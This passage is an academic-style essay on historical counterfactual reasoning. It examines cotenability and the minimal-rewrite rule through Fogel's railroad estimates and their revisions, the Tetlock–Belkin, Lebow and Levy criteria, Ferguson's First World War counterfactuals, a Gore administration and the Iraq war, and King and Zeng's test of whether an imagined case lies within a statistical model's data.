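A similar objection does apply to Fogel's figures. His calculation included steamers that carried grain across the Great Lakes to Buffalo, where workers moved it onto canal barges. A country that could build the steamers of 1890 had the engines, iron and engineers to build locomotives. If early trucks are not cotenable with the absence of railroads, it is hard to see why these steamers are.

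Whether this matters depends on the question. We might ask how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move that year's goods without trains. We then stipulate that railroads are absent and everything else is present, just as a writer may stipulate that Nixon faces the same missiles in October 1962. We can answer this question without a branching point, and Fogel's method suits it.

We might instead ask how rich the United States would have been in 1890 if nobody had ever invented the railroad. That question covers sixty years of altered history, so a calculation for one year cannot answer it without further argument. Fogel argued that railroads had become steadily more efficient since 1850, so if they saved only a small share of national income in 1890, they had saved no larger a share earlier. But this argument concerns how much freight charges would have differed each year in a country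 that had otherwise developed in the same way, and it does not show that the country would have done so.

People often move from the narrow question to the broad one without noticing. Davis, for example, summarizes the book as concluding that the United States would have reached its January 1, 1890 income level by March 31 of that year "if railroads had never been invented". This is an answer to the broad question, but it comes from a calculation that fits the narrow one.

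### Engerman's reply and the price of a boat trip

Stanley Engerman, who had worked with Fogel on the economics of slavery, answered Elster in *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980). He saw little disagreement in principle between Elster and the economic historians. Most of the recent disputes, he thought, were about facts and the size of particular effects, and a focus on broad philosophical questions could obscure this.

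The history of the debate partly supports him, because nobody needed a theory of counterfactuals to argue about Fogel's estimates. Critics whom Leunig reviews asked whether freight rates matched the true cost of carriage and how far demand would have fallen at higher prices. Fogel later accepted the second point and calculated that his agricultural saving would be 28 percent smaller if shipments fell in proportion to the rise in prices.

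But some disputes about magnitudes are also disputes about cotenability, and the most important one concerns the price of shipping by water. Fogel used the rates that boats charged in 1890 and argued that they were, if anything, too high for his purpose, because most waterways had spare capacity and larger orders might have made boats cheaper to build. He thought only the Erie Canal might have been too small. It carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could have carried 10 million, but the loss of the railroads might have added up to 10 million tons to its traffic. If traffic exceeded the canal's capacity, he planned to use the costs of the larger canal that New York State later built.

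But the boats of 1890 were competing with trains. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux*, Fogel used the theory of competitive markets to judge how prices and productivity in water transport would have developed without railroads, and the economist Thomas Holmes criticized him for it. If boat owners kept their prices down because customers could use the railroad instead, rates would have been higher without railroads. The low rates of 1890 would then be like Castro's rule in October 1962, a well-documented fact that may have been true only because the antecedent was false.

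Unlike the assumption of fixed shipments, this error would not be harmless, because it makes the loss look too small. Donaldson and Hornbeck considered the higher water rates that Holmes and James Schmitz thought possible, and estimated that they would increase the loss from removing railroads by 22 percent, from 3.4 to about 4.1 percent of GNP. The correction is real but much too small to make railroads indispensable. Engerman was right that the answer depends on evidence about prices, but historians have to ask what would have stayed the same without railroads to know which prices to investigate.

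### What the land was worth

Donaldson and Hornbeck replaced Fogel's forty-mile limit with a principle they could test. They calculated each county's "market access", which rises when it becomes cheaper to trade with other counties, especially populous ones with few other cheap trading partners. Farmland cannot move, so its price should rise if better access makes farming more profitable. To measure access, they built a database of railroads and waterways and computed the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties.

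They found that from 1870 to 1890, a 1 percent increase in a county's market access raised the value of its farmland by about 1.1 percent. They also looked only at changes in access that came from track laid far away, because prosperous counties may have attracted railroads rather than the other way around. The result was largely the same.

They then removed every railroad from the map of 1890 and recalculated access. The value of American farmland fell by 63.5 percent, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.4 percent of GNP. In a later version of the study, from 2016, the annual loss was 3.2 percent, equivalent to a fall of about 60 percent in land values. Both annual losses are higher than Fogel's total of 2.7 percent, which he had presented as an upper limit. The difference looks less dramatic given that losing all farmland would have cost only 5.35 percent of GNP a year.

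Levy requires connecting principles to have implications we can test on real cases, and this principle does. Hundreds of counties gained access over two decades, and the price of their land shows what the gain was worth. The counterfactual extends the principle beyond these cases, because no county in the data lost its railroads at the same time as every other county.

Fogel had estimated that his 5,000 miles of new canals would have made up for 30 percent of the loss in the farm trade. With this method, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that the canals would have made up for only 13 percent of the total loss to farming. The canals would have brought most farms within forty miles of water, but railroads had brought them much closer than that to cheap transport. Better country roads would have made up for about 20 percent.

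### Which canals people would have built

Fogel chose his imaginary canals carefully. Leunig describes him studying detailed maps for routes and gradients, as a canal engineer would. This shows where Americans could have built canals worth their cost, but not that anyone would have built them.

Swisher, in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, tries to work out which canals Americans would have built without railroads. In his model, which runs from 1830 to 1861, Americans lack the technology for railroads, and transport firms decide which connections to build according to the profit they expect. This comes close to what Elster and Weinryb asked for, since the altered history starts when railroads first appeared and then follows a path that the theory permits.

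The result is far less favorable to canals. The firms' decisions can settle into many different networks, and in the median case output is 45 percent lower than it actually was. When Swisher removes canals instead of railroads, output is 49 percent lower. He concludes that the two worked best together, because some terrain suited canals and some suited tracks. Private firms also build too little when part of the benefit of a new connection goes to the owners of other connections.

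Swisher's 45 percent and Fogel's 2.7 percent measure different things. They cover different years, and Fogel's figure covers only the shipment of farm products. Much of the gap also comes from what each author allows to change. Fogel keeps the nation's output as it was and calculates what it would cost to transport part of it. In Swisher's model, output itself depends on transport costs, so a poor network makes the whole economy smaller. His estimate depends heavily on whether his equations for firms and output are right, and unlike the study of land values, it cannot be based on cases where a similar change really took place. The two estimates illustrate Elster's dilemma, because Swisher traces the altered history much further than Fogel does but needs many more assumptions to do so.

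### Factories and immigrants

In *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), Hornbeck and Rotemberg question the principle that made Fogel's figure an upper limit. The merchant in the example gives up shipments that are worth less than the extra dollar a ton it would cost to send them. That reasoning covers the whole loss only if nobody else loses when he ships less. Paul David had objected in 1969 that cheap transport might let other industries grow and lower their own costs, and suggested that the benefits could be ten times the social saving. David gave no examples, but Leunig offers the mail-order company Sears, which had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could hardly have delivered its goods by canal.

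Hornbeck and Rotemberg measured a related effect with census records of manufacturing. In an average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labor and capital for every dollar they took in. If doubling the inputs would have doubled the output, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume, another dollar of inputs would have produced goods worth about $1.25. Firms were therefore producing less than would have been best for the country, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or because they kept their prices high. When a railroad led them to expand, the country gained about 25 cents for each dollar of added inputs. Without the railroad, the country would have lost that gain and also paid more for freight. Fogel's formula does not include the lost gain.

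The argument requires that firms would have been just as inefficient without railroads. If poor transport had also changed how inefficient they were, the 25 cents would not carry over to the altered history. The paper tests this against the census and finds that the inefficiency in a county did not change systematically when its market access improved. Few historical counterfactual arguments include such a test of a condition they hold fixed.

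They estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower without railroads, holding the total population of the United States at its actual level. They measure productivity as what producers earn minus what producers spend. They add this loss to Fogel's estimate of 2.7 percent, for a total about three times his.

A fixed population is a doubtful condition for a country that had taken in so many immigrants. If railroads made American workers better off, fewer people would have come without them. Hornbeck and Rotemberg therefore also held workers' welfare fixed and let the population fall as needed to maintain it. Productivity then drops by 27 percent, compared with 5.5 percent when the population is fixed.

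Neither condition is likely to be exactly right, and the authors also consider intermediate cases, with fewer workers who are each somewhat worse off. The higher figure, 27 percent, is a large loss to the American economy, but it does not measure how much poorer the average American would have been, because it assumes that the workers who remain in the United States are as well off as they really were. Much of the loss is the output of people who would have lived elsewhere.

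## Tetlock and Belkin's test for historians and its revisions

Goodman and Elster explained what a counterfactual argument needs, but neither left a checklist that a historian could apply to her own draft. The best-known checklist is the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock and of Aaron Belkin, who was then a doctoral candidate in political science. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, ask authors to meet six criteria:

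- Clarity: specify the change you are supposing and the outcome you say would follow.
- Logical consistency, or cotenability: state the connecting principles that lead from the antecedent to the consequent, and make sure that they are cotenable with each other and with the antecedent.
- Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule: choose an antecedent that alters as few well-established facts as possible.
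- Theoretical consistency: use connecting principles that agree with well-established theories.
- Statistical consistency: use connecting principles that agree with well-established statistical generalizations.
- Projectability: work out what else the connecting principles imply, and check it against real cases.

Tetlock and Belkin's list had critics from the start. The volume that published it also contained Fearon's proximity rule, Dawes's demand for statistical evidence and Breslauer's doubts about established theory.

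Clarity is harder to achieve than it sounds. Levy notes that "if Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated" covers several different histories. The assassin, Gavrilo Princip, could have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never tried, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. "There would have been no war" is equally vague. The war could be a local one with Serbia or a world war, and the period could be the summer of 1914 or the next several years.

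The philosopher Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, adds that authors should say which effects of the change they hold fixed. Someone who asks what would have happened to Finland in the 1940s without the Winter War against the Soviet Union has to say whether Finland still goes on to side with Germany. Both versions of the question are legitimate, but their answers may differ.

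### What must be cotenable with what

In Goodman's account, a connecting principle is a law, such as "dry matches light when scratched," and cotenability is a test for the facts an author combines with the antecedent. Tetlock and Belkin apply the test to the connecting principles instead. Their example is Fogel's suggestion that without railroads, engineers would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. They call this a connecting principle, although it is a further claim about what would have happened.

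Levy moves the term further from its original meaning. He uses it for an author's assumptions about what else would have changed or stayed the same, and he credits this usage to Goodman. He also treats Lebow's "enabling counterfactuals" as another name for the same assumptions.

The claim that Al Gore would not have invaded Iraq shows why it helps to distinguish connecting principles, assumptions about what else would have changed, and enabling counterfactuals. A connecting principle in Goodman's sense might be that presidents seldom start wars their senior advisers oppose. The assumption about what else would have changed is that Gore would have chosen advisers who opposed this war. The enabling counterfactual is that a different count in Florida would have put him in office. An author could be right about any two of these and wrong about the third, and would need different evidence for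 each.

The wording of the test also affects which mistakes a historian will notice. The principle "Hawkish presidents tend to answer threats with force" would be just as true if Nixon had won in 1960. A historian who tested only her principles, as the 1996 wording suggests, could accept the claim that Nixon would have bombed the missiles in Cuba. The error is in a factual premise, that Castro would still have ruled Cuba in October 1962. Under Levy's version, she would have to list what else the election might have changed, so she would be more likely to find the error.

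Lebow words the criterion differently again, saying that the antecedent should not undercut the principles that link it to the consequent. In his railroad example, however, the assumption about early engines undercuts the antecedent. Fogel could drop that assumption and keep his calculation, whereas the air-strike claim fails without Castro. Lebow compares history to a mattress in which cutting one spring shifts all the others, and he puts the Nixon case under a separate criterion about the interconnectedness of causes, though it belongs just as well under cotenability.

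In a 2020 post, Virmajoki challenges the requirement itself, arguing that the antecedent need not be consistent with the connecting principles because we can suppose that something from outside brought it about. Suppose a culture of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. The rule of growth implies that there could not have been 8,000 bacteria instead of 4,000 at that point, yet we can use the same rule to work out that, if there had been, there would have been 16,000 an hour later.

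This works for a change that happens once. Somebody adds 4,000 bacteria, and then the rule applies again. But for the culture to stay at 4,000 all day, somebody would have to keep removing bacteria, and we would need to know what else the removals do. A country that goes sixty years without railroads is more like the second case, because whatever stops the first engineer from building one must also stop all the others.

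### Small changes and cotenable ones

A counterfactual can satisfy cotenability or the minimal-rewrite rule without satisfying the other, though authors can easily confuse the two because both concern how much of history stays the same. For example, the air-strike claim satisfies the minimal-rewrite rule, since Nixon needed very few extra votes, but it fails on cotenability.

The 2020 post gives Napoleon with missiles as the sort of claim the minimal-rewrite rule excludes, but such a claim can pass the cotenability test. Suppose we say that if Napoleon had received a battery of modern missiles on the morning of Waterloo, with men who knew how to fire them, he would have destroyed Wellington's army before the Prussians came. The argument holds fixed where Wellington's troops stood that morning and how far away the Prussians were. Missiles that appeared at dawn would not have changed either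 fact, so both conditions are cotenable with the antecedent, even though the antecedent is absurd. Giving France a missile industry to make the antecedent less absurd would remove the cotenability, because a France with such an industry would hardly have been fighting at Waterloo in 1815.

The rule goes back to Max Weber. Lebow explains that Weber thought people's behavior becomes harder to predict the more we disturb their values, goals and circumstances. To ask how the cold war would have gone without Ronald Reagan, Lebow would imagine John Hinckley's bullet lodging a few millimeters closer to a vital organ in 1981, rather than invent a complicated way for Reagan to lose the 1980 election. But he does not think counting the changes is enough, because several small, realistic changes can be better than a single unrealistic one.

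Levy adds a probability test, under which a rewrite of history is better if the antecedent was likely beforehand and the actual event was unlikely. A counterfactual in which the Sarajevo assassination fails meets this test very well. A first attack that day had already failed, and Princip got his chance only because the archduke's car took a wrong turn and stopped in front of him. Levy thinks the assassination was more likely to fail than to succeed.

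The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter limit, that we should consider only alternatives that people contemplated and recorded at the time. Lebow objects that this would exclude accidents, illnesses, oversights and impulsive decisions, including the wrong turn at Sarajevo. Ferguson's limit is also a poor guide to what was possible. Virmajoki points out that few physicists at the end of the nineteenth century thought a fundamental change in physics was plausible, even though one was about to happen.

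Levy would instead ask why leaders neglected an option. If they missed it because a message went astray in a system that normally worked, supposing that the message arrived is a minimal rewrite, but if they ignored the option because they thought its drawbacks too great, supposing that they chose it is not. He makes a similar distinction using game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. A choice outside every equilibrium makes a poor antecedent, because the player had a reason not to make it. But many games have several equilibria, and supposing that history followed a different one is acceptable.

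### How the antecedent comes about

Lebow's most important addition is a separate criterion that enabling counterfactuals should not undercut the antecedent. In his own example, however, the political changes that might have won Nixon the 1960 election could undercut the consequent.

A better example of a counterfactual whose antecedent is undercut by its own causes is the claim that there would have been no cold war if the Soviet Union had been democratic. Levy rejects this claim for a related reason, that whatever made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed too many other things. It might also have prevented the Soviet Union from existing. One obvious route to a democratic Russia is for the Bolsheviks, who founded the Soviet Union in 1922, to lose power soon after 1917.

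Some philosophers think historians worry too much about this. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, argues that we can simply set the antecedent by intervention, as in a causal model. If we suppose that a barometer reading had dropped, the most likely explanation is that the air pressure fell, and then a storm would follow. But to find out whether the reading causes storms, we have to suppose that somebody moved the needle by hand, even though this may be much less likely, especially if the barometer is in an abandoned house.

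Virmajoki therefore rejects asking what conditions would have produced the antecedent and whether they were likely, a practice he finds described in Julian Reiss's work. He thinks this replaces the question of what would have happened if C had been true with the question of what would have happened if D, the most likely cause of C, had been true. In his earlier post, he also says that the replacement never ends, because D would need a likely cause too.

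The argument is convincing if the historian wants to know what difference C made, but it does not help her if she wants to know how history would have gone had things turned out differently, because the cause of the change is then part of the history she is describing.

Lebow's example of the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, involves both questions. Some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have saved many lives. Lebow replies that towns would first have had to recognize that people could affect the spread of disease. They would also have needed the authority and the will to restrict travel and trade over the objections of merchants and the wealthy. He considers both conditions unrealistic for the time, and says that large-scale quarantines against plague began only in the eighteenth century.

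Quarantine was less remote than that date suggests. In 1377 the Adriatic port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to make travelers from infected places wait a month before entering. But by then its citizens had lived through thirty years of recurring plague. They may have come to believe in isolation through that experience, which nobody could have had in 1347.

We can leave this aside and stipulate that the towns closed their gates. Most of what the argument holds fixed is cotenable with that, including the nature of the disease and the routes it traveled, but the food supply is not, because a town that kept out merchants would also have kept out grain. An estimate of the lives saved would therefore have to subtract deaths from hunger. Even a favorable result would show only that quarantine would have worked. To blame the authorities of 1347 for not imposing it, a historian would have to show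 that they could have known about it and carried it out.

### The three lists compared

Lebow and Levy each end up with eight criteria, but they arrange them differently.

| Demand on the author | Tetlock and Belkin | Lebow | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the antecedent and consequent clearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Show cotenability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine enabling counterfactuals | Not separate | Separate criterion | Within cotenability |
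| Consider what else would change | Not separate | Separate criterion | Within cotenability |
| Rewrite as little history as possible | Yes | Yes, where possible | Yes |
| Keep the later story true to known facts | Within the minimal-rewrite rule | Not separate | Separate criterion |
| Rely on established theory | Yes | Cite whatever theories or findings you use | Yes, including limited generalizations |
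| Rely on statistics | Separate criterion | Dropped | Within theory, and not essential |
| Use projectable principles | Separate criterion | Dropped | Within theory |
| Beware of long chains | Not separate | Separate criterion | Separate criterion |
| Ask whether later events would undo the change | Not separate | Separate criterion | Separate criterion |
| Compare rival counterfactuals | Not separate | Not separate | Separate criterion |

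Levy's criterion about known facts was originally the second half of the minimal-rewrite rule. Virmajoki gives an example from Tetlock and Belkin, who reject the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba if the Soviet Union had not sent missiles. The antecedent is acceptable, but the supposed invasion conflicts with the record, because the American government had considered invading and decided that the drawbacks were too great.

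Both revised lists contain a criterion about later events, which covers cases where history returns to its old course. Lebow takes an example from Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, who think the Spanish Armada could easily have landed an army in 1588 and that this army would almost certainly have conquered England. But Philip II's successor was a much less capable ruler of an overextended empire, and they expect England would soon have thrown the Spanish out. Levy's example is the Vietcong attack at Pleiku in 1965, which many people regard as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam. He quotes McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, who said that Pleikus were like streetcars, because another would be along shortly.

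An author who ignores this possibility has usually assumed that the forces behind the original event would have disappeared with it. That assumption is a claim about what would have stayed the same, and she can defend it or give it up like any other such claim.

### The cold war without nuclear weapons

John Mueller argued in 1989 that nuclear weapons had not been needed to keep peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. In his view, both governments were broadly satisfied with the world as it was, remembered the Second World War, and knew how destructive another large conventional war would be. To support this, he reviewed the history of the Cold War and asked whether any major outcome would have been different without nuclear weapons.

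That history includes the Cuban missile crisis. Lebow, who credits the point to Lars-Erik Cederman, asks why Khrushchev would have sent missiles to Cuba if they could carry only conventional explosives. Such missiles could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one. The crisis is therefore not cotenable with the absence of nuclear weapons, and neither is anything later in the cold war that depended on the crisis.

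Fogel defended holding shipments fixed by showing that the error only made his figure for the loss too large. Mueller cannot show whether his own error strengthens or weakens his argument. If the most dangerous crisis of the period had never happened, there would have been one fewer occasion for war. But without nuclear weapons the United States might have invaded Cuba, or the Soviet Union might have used its large army to get its way in Berlin. Lebow says only that relations would have been different, and that nobody can predict whether they would have been better or worse.

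Mueller's connecting principle has a related weakness. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons for all but the first few years of the cold war, so most of the evidence that they were cautious comes from a period when they had the weapons his counterfactual removes. To test the principle without nuclear weapons, we have to look at earlier periods, and memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. A defender could answer that Hitler was exceptional, but would then have to argue that no such leader would have come to power in a world without the bomb.

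Lebow calls Mueller's scenario a "miracle" counterfactual, because preventing the invention of nuclear weapons would require massive changes to a century of science and politics. He also says that most of his criteria do not apply to miracle counterfactuals, which authors use to make people think. This is hard to reconcile with his criticism of Mueller for keeping the missile crisis in the scenario. The criticism seems right and the exemption too broad. If we call the antecedent a miracle, we no longer have to explain how it came about, but we still have to explain what would have followed. Mueller wanted to show that nuclear weapons made little difference to the actual cold war, so he had to be right about the consequences of removing them.

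### Standards for different purposes

More broadly, Lebow objects that criteria based on theory exclude the counterfactuals historians most need, since the best antecedents are often accidents. He thinks demanding proof of the outcome makes sense only for authors who want to test a theory. For most other purposes, he considers the argument's clarity, completeness and consistency more important.

One of those purposes is to counteract hindsight. Lebow and Tetlock asked one group of foreign policy experts how inevitable the missile crisis had been. They told a second group about three points at which events might have gone differently, and gave a third group the same three points with arguments that each was plausible. The more of this material the experts had, the less inevitable they thought the crisis was.

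In another experiment, Lebow and Tetlock asked experts when some peaceful ending to the crisis had become inevitable and when every more violent ending had become impossible. The two questions should have the same answer, but the experts judged the outcome considerably more open to chance when they considered the second.

The experiments show that counterfactuals can change experts' opinions, but not that the new opinions were more accurate. Lebow himself describes the method as using one bias, the tendency to think vivid scenarios more likely than they are, to reduce another. A scenario that fails on cotenability might change opinions just as well. A historian who wants to make her readers' view of the past more accurate, and not just less certain, still has to choose turning points from which events could have gone as she describes.

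Lebow also uses counterfactuals to judge outcomes. He argues that Germany's defeat in the First World War, which many people think was good, was a disaster for Polish Jews, because a victorious Germany would almost certainly have had no Hitler and no Holocaust. Choosing whose interests to consider is a moral decision, but the resulting judgment can be no better supported than the claim about Hitler, which is an ordinary historical counterfactual.

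Only a few uses of counterfactuals seem to escape the requirement. Tetlock and Belkin mention the remark that if Bosnians had been dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter. The speaker doesn't need to explain how dolphins could have lived in Bosnia, because the remark is meant to make listeners ask why NATO waited.

The minimal-rewrite rule depends on the counterfactual's purpose much more than cotenability does. Virmajoki quotes Martin Bunzl's remark that if we want to know what difference an event made, the plausibility of its absence does not really matter. But someone who claims that history could easily have gone another way has to start from a change that could easily have happened.

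### Choosing between theories

Levy thinks that giving up on theory would be worse than working with imperfect generalizations. Historians of real events can follow the documents from one step to the next, but there are no documents for events that never took place, so something else has to determine what comes next. Levy quotes Edgar Kiser and Margaret Levi, who warn that without theory "the number of potential counterfactuals is practically infinite". That would support Carr's complaint about self-serving stories.

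Theory does not remove this danger if every school has its own theory. Tetlock and Belkin worried about "counterfactuals of convenience" and hoped that projectability would expose them. Herrmann and Fischerkeller doubt that it could have done so in Soviet studies, because scholars had not stated either theory, that the Soviet Union was expansionist or that it was defensive, in a form that evidence could refute.

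The 2020 post adds that a failed prediction may be due to some other assumption, and that strict standards might leave historians with nothing to use. Even the well-known hypothesis that democracies do not fight each other has faced objections to its samples, definitions and neglect of other causes. Virmajoki would rather map the different histories that each theory allows. Such a map would show where the theories disagree, but it would give several answers to whether the First World War would have happened anyway.

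Levy's last criterion is to choose between rival counterfactuals by comparing them, and he applies it to Lebow's account of 1914. Lebow argues that if the archduke had lived, the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany by 1917 to abandon its plan for a quick attack on France and adopt a defensive strategy, making war much less likely. Levy finds this plausible, but thinks Germany's leaders would have found it plausible too, which would have given them strong reason to fight before it happened.

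Levy could make this objection without a theory that all political scientists accept, because Lebow is among the scholars who hold that fear of Russia's growing power helped drive Germany to war in 1914. Levy applies the same principle to the following three years. Lebow could still answer that other things that made war possible in 1914 would have been missing by then, and Levy says he would first investigate whether this is so.

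## How often published counterfactuals meet the requirement

Nobody can say from this literature what share of published historical counterfactuals would meet the requirement. Levy calls failures of cotenability "a common problem" in historical work, but he gives only one example, Fogel's motor vehicles, and no count. Lebow's survey of the subject contains no count either. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng 2007) comes closest to providing one, but it covers statistical studies and measures something narrower than cotenability. Critics have instead examined particular books and fields of research, and their criticisms indicate where such arguments go wrong.

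### Two books by Niall Ferguson

Lebow's article reviews *The Pity of War*, which Ferguson wrote, and *Virtual History*, which Ferguson edited. As reviewers usually do, Lebow picks out the main claims, works out what each one assumes, and compares those assumptions with what historians know about the period.

The central counterfactual of *The Pity of War* is that "a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War". In 1913 General Erich Ludendorff wanted to add 300,000 men to the German army. Ferguson argues that Germany could have afforded them, that a shortage of money greatly worried the generals in 1914, and that a more powerful Germany would have shown more restraint.

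Lebow accepts that the government might have found the money. But he finds no support in the book for the connecting principle that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful. He thinks a larger army could just as easily have made German leaders more confident of winning. They would also still have wanted to prop up Austria-Hungary, which was an important reason for risking war in July 1914.

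The argument also fails on cotenability, because it assumes the French and Russian armies would have stayed at their actual size. Lebow points out that if each of those countries had added half as many men as Germany did, the German generals would have been in the same position as before. The European powers were in an arms race, so a response of this kind was likely.

Lebow's other objection deserves less weight. Ferguson himself says that a larger increase in military spending was "politically impossible" in 1913, and Lebow thinks this admission invalidates the counterfactual. The counterfactual does break Ferguson's own rule that historians should examine only options that people considered at the time. But Lebow rejects that rule as too strict, and we can still ask what a larger army would have done even if the German parliament would never have paid for it.

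Ferguson also suggests that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe could have become something like today's European Union. This would have required Germany to defeat France and then Russia, run the continent in a way that benefited its neighbors, gain their acceptance of its leadership, want no further wars or colonies, and become liberal in its politics. Lebow finds no argument in the book for this sequence. Even if each of the six steps had a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of only about 0.26.

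Ferguson words both claims with "might" and "could", so they could be read as asserting only possibilities. But he uses the claim about Britain to answer people who thought a German victory would have been a disaster for British interests, and a one-in-four chance of a good outcome does little to rebut them.

Lebow says that most of the book's other counterfactuals have similar gaps. For example, Ferguson suggests that Ludendorff might have obtained a negotiated peace in spring 1918 by offering to give up Belgium, but gives no reason to think the Allies would have agreed.

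Lebow judges parts of *Virtual History* more favorably. He is convinced by John Adamson's chapter on England without Oliver Cromwell and J. C. D. Clark's on an America that stayed British, but less so by Ferguson's on 1914. He calls Diane Kunz's chapter on Kennedy a "hatchet job" with no serious counterfactual analysis. He gives no individual verdict on the other five historical chapters and does not go through his eight criteria for any chapter, so his review does not provide a score for the book.

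*Potential outcomes, causal inference, and virtual history* (2005), a post on a statistics blog, is more favorable. It describes Ferguson and most of his contributors as "fairly rigorous" in considering only actions that the historical figures were themselves considering. This conflicts with Lebow's view less than it seems, because the praise is for the choice of antecedents, and a chapter can start from an option that a king considered and still be wrong about what else would have changed. Lebow does commend Adamson and Clark for ignoring Ferguson's rule about antecedents.

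### Soviet studies, Iran and revolutions

According to Lebow, three contributors to Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 volume report that counterfactuals of convenience were common in Soviet studies during the cold war. George Breslauer reviewed Western studies of Soviet politics, and Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller studied American policy toward Iran. Many American scholars and policymakers already believed that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion, which made them receptive to counterfactuals that failed Tetlock and Belkin's test.

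After the Cuban missile crisis, many scholars and former officials shared Kennedy's belief that a firmer stand by him would have kept the missiles out of Cuba. Lebow says that they had no evidence for this belief, but that it became conventional wisdom and influenced later decisions, including the American intervention in Vietnam.

Another dispute in the literature that Breslauer discusses was more productive. Defenders of the Soviet system insisted that communism would have developed differently if Lenin had lived longer or if someone other than Stalin had succeeded him. Historians never settled the question, but Lebow thinks arguing about it made them state their assumptions about Stalin, the Communist Party and the Soviet state, and then look for evidence on those assumptions. An auditor might have found few stated principles in the early literature and many in the later literature, with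 no more agreement about Lenin.

Herrmann and Fischerkeller's main complaint about the work on Iran is that supposed base rates were often ideological convictions, which is a problem with connecting principles rather than cotenability. Edgar Kiser and Margaret Levi wrote about theories of revolution, but Lebow reports only the standard they propose, not whether those theories meet it. They want researchers to use counterfactuals as a substitute when direct evidence is scarce, and to derive them from a general theory that explains how individuals behave and specifies the conditions under which it applies. Hempel's principle that growing discontent leads to revolution would fail this standard because it does neither. Lebow gives no figures from any of the three chapters, such as the number of works examined or the number that failed.

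### President Gore and the Iraq war

People who blame George W. Bush for the 2003 invasion of Iraq usually imply that Al Gore would not have ordered it. Levy observes that many scholars debated how much Bush's beliefs and personality had caused the war, but few thought to investigate Gore's. Harvey did so in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2012) and concluded that a Gore administration would probably have gone to war too.

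Harvey's argument is unusually explicit, so a critic can dispute its conditions one at a time. According to Levy, Harvey examined Gore's beliefs and personality, the views of Gore's likely advisers, the constraints government organizations place on a president, public opinion, and the failures of American intelligence. He also considered how Gore would have dealt with Saddam Hussein and with allied leaders.

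Some of these background facts are safer to hold fixed than others. Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq since 1979, and a different election result in Florida would not have changed that. Public opinion in early 2003 is more doubtful, because by then the Bush administration had spent months making the case for war. Anyone who uses polls from that period to show what pressure Gore would have faced must explain why the public would have felt the same without that campaign.

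Levy describes the study as "widely praised but contested". Elizabeth Saunders, who praised it, credits Harvey with questioning assumptions about Gore's foreign policy that people had seldom acknowledged or tested. Yet her own research suggests an objection to his argument. She studies how presidents' perceptions of threats affect their interventions abroad, and argues that when Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy, the perception of threats changed while little else did. If it could change when a Democrat was replaced by his own vice president, it could also have been different with Gore in place of Bush.

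Bruce Gilley, in a review that the publisher of Harvey's book quotes, accuses those who blame Bush of failing to show that changing one variable would make all the others irrelevant. But these opponents of Harvey need to show only that the other pressures toward war would not have been enough without Bush. Similarly, a match has to be both dry and scratched to light, and if nobody scratches it, its dryness is still relevant but not enough by itself. Harvey's evidence about advisers, intelligence and public opinion is relevant because it suggests that the other pressures might have been enough.

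### Statistical studies and the range of their data

Researchers who use statistics also make counterfactual claims, often without noticing. Someone who estimates the effect of democracy on war fits an equation to data about many countries, and that equation produces a prediction for any country, real or imagined. In King and Zeng's example, an equation in which an extra year of education adds $1,000 to annual income also implies that fifty extra years would add $50,000.

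A straight line and a curve may fit the same data equally well but give very different answers for cases far from the data. King and Zeng call this model dependence. They prove that it can get worse the further the imagined case is from the real ones, and they offer two ways to detect it without trying every possible equation.

One way to test a counterfactual is to check whether the imagined case lies within the range of the data. If we know how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three, an estimate for two disasters lies within the range, but an estimate for four does not. With two variables, we can picture each country as a nail in a board and stretch a rubber band around the nails. The area inside the band is called the convex hull, and the idea extends to any number of variables. A case can fall outside the hull even if each of its values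 is common. For example, a data set might contain many democracies and many very poor countries, but no very poor democracies.

The other method is to measure the distance between the imagined case i and each real case j:

distance = (1/K) × Σₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ| / rₖ

Here K is the number of variables, xᵢₖ is the value of variable k in case i, and rₖ is the difference between that variable's highest and lowest values in the data. Suppose there are two variables, and the cases differ by 2 points on one with a range of 10 and by 20 points on the other with a range of 200. The distance is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. In their study of democracy, King and Zeng treat a real case as nearby if the distance is no more than about 0.1.

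For that study, King and Zeng used a well-known dataset on state failure, which includes variables such as trade openness, infant mortality, population density and legislative effectiveness. Each observation describes one country in one year. They changed the type of government in each observation and left the other variables as they were.

| Imagined change | Observations | Share within the range of the data |
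|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.6% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% |

Only 28.4 percent of the 5,814 changes between full democracy and autocracy stayed within the range. Smaller changes stayed within it much more often, which supports the advice to rewrite as little history as possible. A return to autocracy in Poland in 1990 was within the range, unlike autocracy in Canada in 1996. Full democracy in Haiti was within it in the early 1990s, but by 1996 conditions there had worsened so much that it no longer was.

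King and Zeng gathered about twenty recent articles that used similar variables and inferred that their results would apply at least roughly to such work. They did not test each article, so 28.4 percent is not the share of published studies that pass.

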